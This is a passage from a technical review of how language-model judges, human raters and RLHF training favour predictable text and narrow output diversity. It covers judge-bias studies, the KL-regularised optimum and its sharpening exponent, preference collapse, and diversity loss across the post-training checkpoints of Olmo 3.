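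No published analysis seems to have run this regression. Zhang and colleagues had the likelihoods but controlled for only one rating, correctness. Wang and colleagues had all the ratings but no likelihoods.

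## Language models as raters of predictable and unpredictable text

Developers can replace human preference labels with labels from a language model, and *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) notes that some have done so at scale. Lambert adds that in academic work such labels perform about as well as human ones, though the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. If the labelling model favours probable text, an assistant trained on its labels can learn the same preference from data no person judged. GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback matched the more probable response about as often as people's choices did in HelpSteer2, but the two datasets contain different responses, so these agreement rates don't settle whether this happens.

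### Judges that overrate probable text

Researchers use the term "judge" for a language model that scores or compares texts. Like judges, people tend to rate probable text higher, sometimes for good reason, so the useful measurement is how much more a judge's ratings favor probable text than people's ratings do.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) subtracted the human score for each text from a language model judge's score and correlated the difference with the text's log-likelihood (*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*). A positive correlation means that the judge overrates probable text. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B on sentences written from data records and on corrections of ungrammatical sentences. The correlations on these two tasks were 0.38 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5, and 0.17 and 0.21 for Llama 2. OpenAI's interface did not return likelihoods for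 GPT-3.5, so the team used Llama 2's for both judges. GPT-3.5 therefore overrated text that was probable under a different model, which suggests that it favors conventional text in general.

On the data-record task, GPT-3.5's bias was larger for relevance (0.43), which depends on the source data, than for fluency (0.26). Showing Llama 2 eight of its most biased cases with the human scores reduced its overall correlation on that task from 0.17 to 0.02. The same method reduced GPT-3.5's correlation less, from 0.38 to 0.32.

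*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4 with human experts on 1,600 summaries of news articles. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had a mean perplexity of 5.34, compared with 8.15 for those it rated 2. For summaries the experts rated 5 and 2, the means were 6.36 and 6.80. GPT-4's coherence ratings also varied with the perplexity of the source article (6.51 at a rating of 5, 8.32 at a rating of 2), while the experts' did not. An article's predictability should have little to do with whether its summary is coherent, so this is fairly good evidence of bias. The size of the bias is less certain because the paper doesn't give the number of summaries at each rating. If GPT-4 awarded fewer 5s than the experts, its top group would look more extreme for that reason alone.

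Both of those teams used scores, but Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used choices between pairs of chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena that users had already voted on. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity under the judge itself and compared how often the judge and the users picked the lower-perplexity reply in each group. Four of six early open chat models favored the lower-perplexity reply more strongly than the users did, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges.

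Wataoka and colleagues studied why judges favour their own writing. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when users preferred GPT-4's reply, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's. The researchers could not get perplexities for GPT-4, but for most of the open judges, the win rate at a given perplexity difference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the replies. They concluded that self-preference is largely a preference for low-perplexity text.

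Length could account for some of this, as with human raters. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, describe a notable bias toward longer responses among model judges. Wataoka and colleagues did not control for length.

Pooling human and machine text can also produce a misleading correlation. Tutone and colleagues collected stories from Reddit users and five recent models. Human readers rated the two groups almost equally for creativity (3.16 for the human stories, 3.27 for the machine ones), but Llama 3.3 70B gave every machine story a perfect 5 for creativity, fluency and four other qualities. Its scores fell as perplexity rose on all eleven qualities. A judge that rates machine prose higher will produce that result if machine prose is also more predictable, even if predictability itself doesn't affect its ratings. Among the machine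 stories alone, the correlation between Llama's scores and perplexity was very weak and positive. Among the human stories it was negative, as it was for the human readers.

### Following a judge through its training

*Is the Judge Its Twin?*, by Arman Nik Khah and Arvin Bahreini, examines how a judge's lean toward predictable or unpredictable text changes during training, which none of the studies above did. It uses two families of 7-billion-parameter models with public checkpoints. OLMo-2 has base, SFT and DPO models, and a final model with further reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Zephyr has base (Mistral 7B), SFT and DPO models. The worry was that post-training makes a model write more predictably and, as a judge, reward predictable writing.

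Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and 1,389 remained after the empty ones were dropped. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured each story's average surprise per token under a base model. They first scored each story without its prompt, which raised the surprise of the opening tokens and so made short stories look very surprising. One story consisting of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token, while typical stories score about 2. They fixed this by putting the prompt before the story and averaging over only the story's tokens.

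A model predicts its own samples easily, so each family's stories were scored with the other family's base model. By this measure, post-training made the writing more predictable. OLMo-2's post-trained models wrote stories 7% to 9% less surprising per token than their base model's, and Zephyr's wrote stories 24% to 25% less surprising.

For the judging, each model compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. A base model can't follow instructions reliably, so Nik Khah and Bahreini showed it two stories followed by an unfinished sentence and read off the probability it gave to "A" or "B" as the next token. They averaged over both display orders and fitted

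P(judge picks x) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means the judge favours the more predictable story at equal length. This is the length term that the HelpSteer regression lacks.

A slope is uninformative if the judge can't tell good text from bad, so each judge also chose between a story and the same words in random order. The question was either which story was "better" or which was "more creative."

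| Judge | Picks intact story, "better" | Picks intact story, "more creative" | Slope b for "better" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% | −0.057 (−0.12 to −0.01) |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% | −0.048 (−0.11 to +0.01) |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% | −0.064 (−0.16 to +0.03) |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% | −0.069 (−0.18 to +0.03) |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% | +0.024 (−0.01 to +0.06) |
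| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% | +0.023 (−0.02 to +0.08) |
| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% | +0.076 (−0.03 to +0.20) |

Every trained judge failed the check for "more creative". Most of them answered "A" whichever story came first, and Zephyr's SFT model picked the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that it treats "creative" as "unusual". They therefore relied on "better", which every judge passed. (Their "better" sentence accidentally read "The more better response", but the two SFT judges also passed with the grammar corrected.)

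When asked which story is "better", OLMo-2's judges slightly favor predictable stories and Zephyr's slightly favor less predictable ones, but only the OLMo-2 base model's slope has an interval that excludes zero. These slopes are small. The human raters' α of 0.57 in HelpSteer corresponds to a slope of about 0.14 per nat near an even choice (α divided by 4), and the OLMo-2 base model's slope is about 40% of that.

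For every trained judge, the best estimate of how much the lean toward predictable text grew during training was under one percentage point. The uncertainty is larger than that because there were only ten prompts. The one-sided 95% upper bound was 2.7 points for a pair with an average gap in surprise and about 5 points for pairs with the widest gaps. Expressed as a slope, the largest bound is about 0.07 per nat, half the human figure from HelpSteer. The experiment therefore rules out that training gave these judges a strong new preference for predictable text, but not a modest one.

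Even the sign of a slope is hard to interpret. The two stories in each pair came from different training stages, and later stages write more predictably, so a judge that favored later-stage writing for its polish would seem to favor predictable writing. The slopes of OLMo-2's three trained judges for "better" were between −0.07 and −0.05, but between −0.01 and +0.01 once Nik Khah and Bahreini added the stage difference to the regression. They therefore make no claim about the sign.

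Training did change how the judges responded to length. Zephyr's tendency to call the longer story "better" more than doubled from base to DPO, and OLMo-2's tendency to call the shorter one "better" also more than doubled. A regression without a length term would have mixed these changes into b.

### Trying to vary predictability alone

The way around the stage problem is to take stories from one model at one stage, matched on length and quality, that differ only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build such pairs with Zephyr's DPO model and twelve prompts, and this time they let the stories finish. They kept a pair only if the longer story was at most 1.25 times the length of the shorter one. They had three ways to get a less predictable story:

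| Method | What they did | Extra surprise, nats per token | Coherence, less predictable side | Coherence, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Told the model to write a response with under 10% probability | −0.03 | Not read | Not read |
| Heating | Raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 | +0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Selecting | Paired ordinary stories that happened to differ | +0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

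The sides are those the method was meant to produce. In one heated pair the hotter story was actually the more predictable one.

Asking the model for less predictable stories failed and, if anything, made them slightly more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that the model used melodrama such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, to which a base model may well assign high probability.

When pairs are chosen for having the widest gaps, part of each gap is due to chance. The researchers therefore chose pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the gap on the other half, which reduced it from 0.26 to 0.18 nats per token.

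For the coherence scores, the two authors read four heated pairs and four selected pairs without knowing which story was which. They scored each story from 1 to 5, settled differences by discussion and recorded the results before opening the key. They had decided in advance that for a method to pass, every less predictable story had to score at least 3, and the median of those stories had to be at least 4. Both methods failed. In one heated story, a river appears on a map, "hasn't existed for centuries", and is then erased from the map. In one selected story, a clock is a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next.

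The two authors read only eight pairs, a tiny sample, and had chosen four of them for their wide gaps. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight. If they had no preference, there would be about a 14% chance (37 in 256) of their picking the more predictable story at least six times.

The less predictable stories from this writer were too often broken, so a judge that chose the more predictable story might have been right. Nik Khah and Bahreini did not run a judge on these pairs.

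Predictability and coherence are hard to separate at the level of the whole story, but a story's most surprising sentences are mostly openings and odd premises, not mistakes. Before scoring any sentences, the authors marked seven that broke the logic of three stories. Only one was in the most surprising quarter of its story, where about two would be expected by chance. Controlling for average surprise in a regression is therefore not a substitute for controlling for coherence. Zephyr dates from 2023, and a current model would write fewer stories with broken logic, which might make the experiment work.

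### Why the studies disagree

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful comparison, a larger study of pairwise choices that also controls for length. It collected 9,312 judgements in which judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared the families' responses. A family's responses got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. Responses from a judge's own family were also about twice as probable per token under that judge. After controlling for length, quality and style, one standard deviation of extra likelihood multiplied the odds of a win by about 1.15, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 54%. Adding likelihood to the regression also cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues warn that this is not the share of the same-family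 effect that likelihood causes.

| Study | Judges | Judgement | Model that supplied the likelihoods | Length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohi and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B | Scores | Llama 2 13B | No |
| Stureborg and colleagues | GPT-4 | Scores | A GPT-3 model | No |
| Wataoka and colleagues | Open chat models | Choices | The judge itself | No |
| Tutone and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Scores | The judge itself | No |
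| Awuni and colleagues | Four families, 27B to 72B | Choices | The judge itself | Yes |
| Nik Khah and Bahreini | Two families, 7B | Choices | Base models | Yes |

The two studies with a length term found the smaller preferences, so length may explain part of the effect. But Awuni and colleagues' 54% is probably too low. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when its answer changed, which happened 55% of the time, so much of any real preference was counted as ties.

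The difference between scoring texts and choosing between them is a less promising explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges favour their own outputs considerably more in pairwise choices than when they give scores or tick off criteria. If the same held for predictable text, Nik Khah and Bahreini's choices should have shown a larger lean towards it than the scoring studies did. It may matter more that the scoring studies pooled texts written for many different inputs. GPT-4's ratings followed the source article's perplexity, and comparing two responses to one prompt removes that effect.

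A judge's size doesn't explain much either. Wataoka and colleagues' 7B judge favored predictable text more than people did. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters showed a smaller same-family preference than the large ones (4.6 points versus 6.7), but the gap disappeared when the team reran the small judges at higher numerical precision on a third of the prompts.

For the choices Wataoka and colleagues studied, whether the judge wrote the text itself matters less than one might expect, but Pombal and colleagues found a limit to this. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity under each judge, judges still wrongly passed their own failing code on coding problems 1.48 times as often as unrelated models' failing code (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). The ratio was only 1.03 on medical chat and 0.94 on instruction-following. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports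 correlations of −0.3 to −0.4 between a multilingual judge's preference and the perplexity difference. It also found that the judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones at equal perplexity.

The most important difference seems to be which model supplied the likelihoods. Wataoka, Awuni and their colleagues used the judge itself, after its post-training. Nik Khah and Bahreini used base models, and their results show that likelihoods under base and post-trained models can differ greatly. From OLMo-2's base stories to its DPO stories, surprise under Mistral's base model fell by 0.13 nats per token. Over the same stories, surprise under OLMo-2's final model fell by a full nat more than it did under OLMo-2's base model. A judge could therefore strongly favour text that is probable under the judge itself, while the text's probability under a base model has little effect. If so, training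 an assistant on the judge's labels would push it toward the judge's own style. This would also narrow the assistant's outputs, but through a different mechanism from the one Zhang and colleagues propose. A regression that includes both likelihoods would test this, but none of these teams ran one.

Even when people provide every label, a language model still acts as a rater, because the reward model trained on those labels is itself a language model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models on single-token responses. More common words got higher scores from all ten models when the prompt asked about the "best" thing, from eight when it asked about the "greatest" and from seven when it asked about the "worst". The effect remained after controlling for how positive the words were. The proposed explanation is that the pretrained model's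 estimates of how common words are still influence the reward. People may also have preferred common words in the training data. These results may not apply to full responses, where a rare word can be the most probable one.

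## What theory predicts from a positive typicality weight

The preference for typical text in HelpSteer is slight, and on its own it hardly explains why a model would tell the same joke five times out of five. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for how much training amplifies this preference. The algebra is correct, but the published typicality weight, α, does not fit the formula as printed, and training can narrow a model's outputs even when α is zero.

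### Where the exponent comes from

In the usual form of RLHF, an algorithm adjusts a model π to maximise

(average reward r of the responses π writes) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the responses y that π generates. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as π favours responses that are unlikely under π_ref. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

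A rearrangement that Tan and colleagues also use gives the best possible π. Writing out the KL term and taking β outside turns the objective into

β × average of [ r(y)/β + log π_ref(y) − log π(y) ]

The first two terms inside the brackets are the logarithm of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Let Z be the sum of that product over all possible responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution:

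π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The ideal trained model therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

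Zhang and colleagues then insert their reward, r = r_true + α log π_ref + ε. The exponential splits into three factors:

e^(r/β) = e^(r_true/β) × π_ref^(α/β) × e^(ε/β)

The last factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels against Z. The middle factor joins the π_ref already there:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

This γ is the sharpening exponent. In the Bayesian reading, training counts the prior once because of the KL penalty and another α/β times because raters prefer text that is already likely under the prior.

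Suppose a prompt has four equally good answers, each one token long. The table applies the formula with α at 0.57, the HelpSteer estimate.

| Answer | Base model | Trained, β = 1 (γ = 1.57) | Trained, β = 0.1 (γ = 6.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Two people who send the prompt to the base model get the same answer 30% of the time, and training with a β of 0.1 raises this to 77%. The result depends on β as much as on α. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01 the exponent is 58, and answer A gets nearly all the probability.

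A clearly better response can still overcome the effect of typicality, since Zhang and colleagues apply the argument only to responses with about the same true reward. At a β of 0.1, D becomes as likely as A if raters who ignored typicality would choose D over A 72% of the time. With α at zero, 53% or 54% would be enough.

The exponent γ also differs from a lower sampling temperature, although Zhang and colleagues compare the two. Temperature changes the probabilities of one token at a time, whereas γ acts on the probability of the whole response. Slocum and colleagues point out that scaling whole responses keeps them in the same order of probability, but scaling token by token may not.

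### Total or per-token log-likelihood

The reward equation contains the total log-likelihood, while the regression on HelpSteer used the per-token average. This difference did not matter for the four answers, because each was one token long, but it matters for longer replies. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss it, and the calculations that follow are not in their paper.

If raters respond to the average, the typicality term for a reply of n tokens is α times the total divided by n. The exponent becomes

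γ = 1 + α/(nβ)

| Tokens in the reply | γ at α = 0.57, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 1.57 |
| 50 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.006 |

HelpSteer's data support the per-token reading and rule out the total reading. Suppose two equally correct replies of 200 tokens differ by 0.4 nats per token, or 80 nats in total. On the per-token reading, the gap in reward is 0.57 × 0.4 ≈ 0.23, and raters choose the more typical reply 56% of the time. On the total reading, the gap is 0.57 × 80 ≈ 46, and raters would choose the less typical reply about once in 10²⁰ comparisons. But a gap of 0.4 nats per token is smaller than the standard deviation among HelpSteer's correctness-matched pairs, and the less typical response often wins in those pairs.

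The effect of length supports the same conclusion. If the weight applies to total log-likelihood, each extra token with a surprise of 1 nat would lower a reply's log-odds of being preferred by 0.57. A reply ten such tokens longer than an equally good rival would then lose more than 99% of the time, but annotators usually prefer the longer reply.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, used a reward of this kind to train three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. In one condition the only reward was the reply's total log-likelihood under the starting model, with no KL penalty. The newest model's replies became steadily shorter and less varied. Another model, Qwen2.5 3B, solved 63.5% of a standard set of 500 problems at its best checkpoint but only 19.6% at the end of training. When the researchers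 fixed the length of the replies, so that a model could not raise its reward by stopping early, the same model still solved 60.0% at the end. The training reward rose throughout the run they monitored, so the objective was at fault, not the optimizer.

This condition is extreme because it doesn't reward correctness. But an assistant trained on raters who put a weight of 0.57 on total log-likelihood would also be pushed toward very short replies. In practice, people more often complain that assistants are long-winded.

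Even an exponent of 1.03 can have a large effect. At a β of 0.1, the per-token reading multiplies the odds of the more typical of the two 200-token replies by e^(0.23/0.1), or about 10. To estimate the effect on a whole set of replies, suppose the average log-probabilities per token of a model's replies to a prompt follow a bell curve with an SD of 0.44, which is HelpSteer's SD of 0.62 for differences between replies, divided by √2. Training then moves the centre of the curve toward more probable text by (α/β) × SD², or 5.7 × 0.19 ≈ 1.1 nats per token.

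A shift of 1.1 nats per token is implausibly large. HelpSteer reports perplexities for several assistants that correspond to only 1.1 to 2.1 nats per token under Llama 2, so the shift would leave some of them with almost no surprise. At a β of 1, the shift would be about 0.1. Per-token averages also vary less among longer replies, which reduces the shift further. With the corrected units, the prediction is no longer absurd, but it is still too strong at the usual β, probably because one or more of the formula's other assumptions fail.

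### What else must hold

The formula uses π_ref for two things, the reference model in the KL penalty and the base model whose probabilities measure typicality. In practice they are seldom the same. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that the reference is typically a model after supervised fine-tuning. The two base models that supplied HelpSteer's likelihoods were not the reference for anybody's training on HelpSteer, as far as Zhang and colleagues report. With separate models, the optimum is

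π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β)

and the exponents no longer add up to γ. If fine-tuning had made the four answers equally likely, training at a β of 0.1 would still give them probabilities of 0.82, 0.16, 0.02 and 0.00. If fine-tuning had already narrowed them, that narrowing would carry over as well, and someone who looked only at the final model could mistake it for an effect of the raters' taste.

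The reward model must also reproduce the raters' α. It learns from a limited set of responses and then scores whatever the model under training produces. The same paper on generalisation lists this shift as something a theory of RLHF must handle. A typicality bonus pushes the shift toward the very probable text that preference data hardly cover and that raters in the GPT-2 experiments marked down.

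Even a faithful reward model may use a different scale. The optimum depends only on the ratio r/β, so halving both the rewards and β leaves it unchanged. An α of 0.57 is in Bradley–Terry log-odds units, so combining it with a published β is valid only if the team that chose that β kept its rewards in those units.

Finally, the formula assumes that training reaches the optimum. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) states two working hypotheses, that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. Actual training often stops early, which leaves the model less sharp than the formula implies. Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI stopped early deliberately to limit bias. The small DPO model that Chen and colleagues tracked seldom overturned its initial rankings.

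Some developers also drop the KL penalty, particularly for tasks whose answers a program can check. Mittal and colleagues cite several such recipes. When β is zero, the exponent has no finite value, and the optimum puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Any positive α, however small, would then break every tie in favour of the most typical response.

### Collapse without any typicality bias

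Two other accounts start from the same optimum and leave α out. Both are easiest to see with the prompt that Xiao and colleagues use, "Please suggest a drink", and two possible answers, coffee and tea. For two answers, the optimum becomes a rule about odds:

odds of coffee after training = (odds of coffee under π_ref) × (odds that a rater prefers coffee)^(1/β)

| Reference model's share for coffee | Raters who prefer coffee | β | Trained model's share for coffee |
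|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1 | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.1 | 99.9999% |
| 50% | 57% | 0.1 | 94% |
| 90% | 50% | any | 90% |
| 99% | 20% | 1 | 96% |

The last two rows illustrate Xiao and colleagues' argument that the trained model inherits the reference model's preferences even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. When the reference model's preferences are extremely lopsided, the raters' preferences have almost no effect, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence from the same broad family does not remove the problem.

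To see whether this lopsidedness occurs in practice, they had models generate two replies to each of many prompts and compared the replies' probabilities under the reference model. With both Llama 2 7B and the smaller OPT 1.3B, the reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one reply, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that differences in length cause the lopsidedness.

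This is weaker evidence of lost variety than it looks. There are so many possible replies of a few hundred tokens that a model can assign one reply e^50 times the probability of another and still often write replies of both kinds. When raters are indifferent, as in the fourth row, the trained model's odds equal the reference model's odds, so preference collapse preserves the reference model's variety exactly. Preference collapse can therefore explain why a minority's taste disappears, but not why an assistant is less varied than the model it started from.

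Slocum and colleagues show that when a share p of raters prefers one answer, the optimal policy gives that answer a weight of π_ref × p^(1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. At a β of 0.1, the shares are raised to the tenth power, so a four-to-one majority becomes about a million to one. With no KL penalty, the optimal policy always chooses the majority answer, even if only 51% of raters prefer it.

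Any consistent preference among raters can narrow a model's output, not just a preference for typical text. If raters choose coffee 57% of the time, roughly the rate at which the more typical response wins in HelpSteer, a β of 0.1 produces a model that suggests it 94% of the time, whether they chose it for being conventional or for being hot. Errors in the reward model have the same effect. An error of 0.2 in log-odds is equivalent to a 55% majority, which the same β amplifies to 88%. That error is larger than the advantage typicality gives answer A over B in the first table, which is 0.57 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.16. Even a slightly inaccurate reward model could therefore narrow output as much as the measured preference for typical text does.

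A typicality bonus always helps the answers that the base model already favours, whereas unrelated errors would help different answers for different prompts and reward models. *The One-Word Census* found that many models converge on the same answers, which fits a shared bias better than independent errors. But models with similar pretraining data would also share favourites, so this evidence is only suggestive.

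Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes desirable. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate among raters in the HH dataset and note that much of it is probably random error. If 80% of raters chose the correct answer and the rest made mistakes, the model should give the correct answer nearly every time. The same amplification is a problem for jokes and political opinions, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish these from questions with a correct answer.

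Both teams propose changing the training objective. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a reward for varied output, which in theory makes the model reproduce the raters' split exactly. In practice, OPT 1.3B produced unreadable text, with a perplexity above 2,300 against about 7 for standard training, because the new objective had no term to keep its output close to natural language. Keeping the KL penalty only for replies to which the reference model assigns low probability solved this, and brought the trained models 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences on their measure.

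Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into a reward for variety and a penalty for straying from the reference model, and gave the variety reward its own weight, η. The exponent on the reference model is then β/η, or (α + β)/η with a typicality term. Setting η to α + β, or 0.67 in the four-answer example, would restore the base model's probabilities without removing the bias from the data. But η also divides the true reward, so the model would become less selective about quality too.

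A similar dispute exists in reinforcement learning on checkable problems, where there are no raters. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the collapse to the target distribution, which follows from the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the KL penalty. Two common settings, a weak penalty and equal rewards for every correct answer, are together enough to concentrate this distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximising the average reward. It treats the KL penalty as one of several common countermeasures, under which collapse persists even with careful tuning.

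*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how this happens during training. The algorithm can reinforce only the solutions that the model samples, so a correct solution that starts out probable is more likely to be reinforced than a rare one. Each reinforced solution gains probability in proportion to what it already had, which alone would keep the ratios between correct solutions unchanged. The distribution narrows because some rare correct solutions are never sampled and so gain nothing.

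Concentrating on outputs that are probable under the base model can even help when the probable answer tends to be right. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) used a model's own log-likelihood as the reward and did better than always choosing the most likely next token across a range of reasoning tasks. In experiments by Mittal and colleagues, sharpening also raised accuracy at first, but further sharpening destroyed it.

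### Why likelihood and reward trade off in a trained model

Tan and colleagues drew a different prediction from the optimum. It concerns text written by a model that has already had preference training, and it has the opposite sign. Write p for the original model and q for the trained one. Taking logarithms of the optimum gives, for any response y,

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Now sample a large batch of responses from q. The average of log q(y) over the batch settles near −H, where H is the trained model's entropy, in the same way that the surprise of a long run of coin flips settles near its expected value. The left side is then practically constant, and so is log Z. It follows that

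(average log p) + (average r)/β ≈ log Z − H

so a batch that scores higher on one average must score lower on the other. If the right side is −40 and β is 0.1, a batch with an average log-likelihood of −45 has an average reward near 0.5, and a batch at −47 has one near 0.7. Tan and colleagues prove that the chance of a batch missing this line by more than any fixed margin falls at least in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of responses in it. For transformer models it falls exponentially.

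The result holds whatever the relationship between individual responses, which may well run the other way. A small invented example has two responses from each of two sampling settings:

| Setting | Log-likelihood | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | −60 | 1 |
| Cool | −20 | 5 |
| Hot | −70 | 2 |
| Hot | −30 | 6 |

In each setting the more probable response has the higher reward, and the correlation across all four responses is 0.88. But the trend reverses when the responses are averaged by batch. The cool batch has a mean log-probability of −40 and a mean reward of 3, while the hot batch has means of −50 and 4. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

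The two correlations from Llama 2, 0.38 between individual responses and −0.93 between batch averages, have this pattern, but it is less clear how far they confirm the proposition. Large random batches from one model have nearly the same averages, because each average converges separately, so the line appears only if the researchers make the batches differ. They did this by varying the sampling method and the temperature. They explain why a sampling method moves a batch along the line for methods that discard unlikely tokens, but their argument assumes the temperature doesn't change. The 50,000 batches were also resampled from only 25 sets of 2,000 texts, so the −0.93 is based on about 25 independent points.

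Two further tests have the trade-off partly built in. One used 1,000 artificial "strings" and found a correlation of −0.92 between batches, and the other used a version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO and found −0.97. In both, Tan and colleagues calculated the reward from the ratio of the trained model's probability to the original model's, so the reward tends to fall as the original probability rises. Of the three experiments, only the one on Llama 2 avoids this problem, because it used a separately trained reward model.

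A negative correlation between batches is not evidence against a positive typicality weight. At the optimum, the slope of average reward against average log-likelihood is −β for any α, so batch averages cannot show what raters like. The 47% to 48% agreement that OpenAI found in 2020 for summaries by a model trained on feedback is a different effect. It comes from pairs of individual summaries, and length alone predicts it. Estimating α from a trained model's text requires comparing responses to the same prompt at the same sampling setting, because pooling several temperatures or comparing the averages of different models mixes raters' preferences with the trade-off between reward and likelihood.

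## At which training stage models lose diversity

DPO and RLHF are the only post-training stages that use preference pairs. If raters' preference for typical text were the main cause of mode collapse, models should lose most of their diversity during those stages. Some developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage, so researchers can test this by measuring diversity at each one.

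### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* All have 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct line answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Six "RL-Zero" models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

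Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including news summaries, arithmetic, code, stories and questions about contested values. The main measure is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A second measure uses the same embeddings to estimate how many different answers the 16 amount to. A third counts distinct word sequences, and a fourth checks whether the answers contradict each other.

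The table gives the change in the main measure at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its diversity before preference training, with only 38% left after SFT. Instruct's SFT started from that model, and training on answers from a wider range of sources raised diversity to 62%. DPO then removed over a third of what Instruct had after SFT. That drop looks more consistent with the typicality account than the Think results do, but it mostly reversed the gain from Instruct's SFT. We can't tell from these checkpoints what the Instruct data would have done to the base model directly.

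The typicality account also does not match the tasks on which DPO narrowed the Instruct model. A preference for typical text should matter most when many answers are equally good, as with stories. Based on the per-task scores, DPO removed 53% of the base model's diversity on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 63% on predicting the output of code, but only 9% on stories and 11% on questions about contested values. Lower diversity before DPO does not fully explain the small loss on stories, which entered DPO with about half of the base model's diversity and lost less than a fifth of that. One-sentence news summaries entered with 63% and lost about 70% of it.

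Story diversity fell by 63% over training in both model lines, mostly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The 16 stories were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct stories for the base model and 2.6 for the trained models. The Think model's wording became more varied even as its content converged, so a count of distinct phrases would not have shown the collapse. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons.

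The 97% figure is weak evidence about typicality, because an untrained 7-billion-parameter model often writes a poor story or none at all. It does show that pairwise judging misses repetition, since a judge who sees two stories at a time cannot notice that the better one resembles the other 15. Human raters of preference pairs have the same problem, so their choices do not penalise repetition.

### Wrong answers removed and correct answers narrowed

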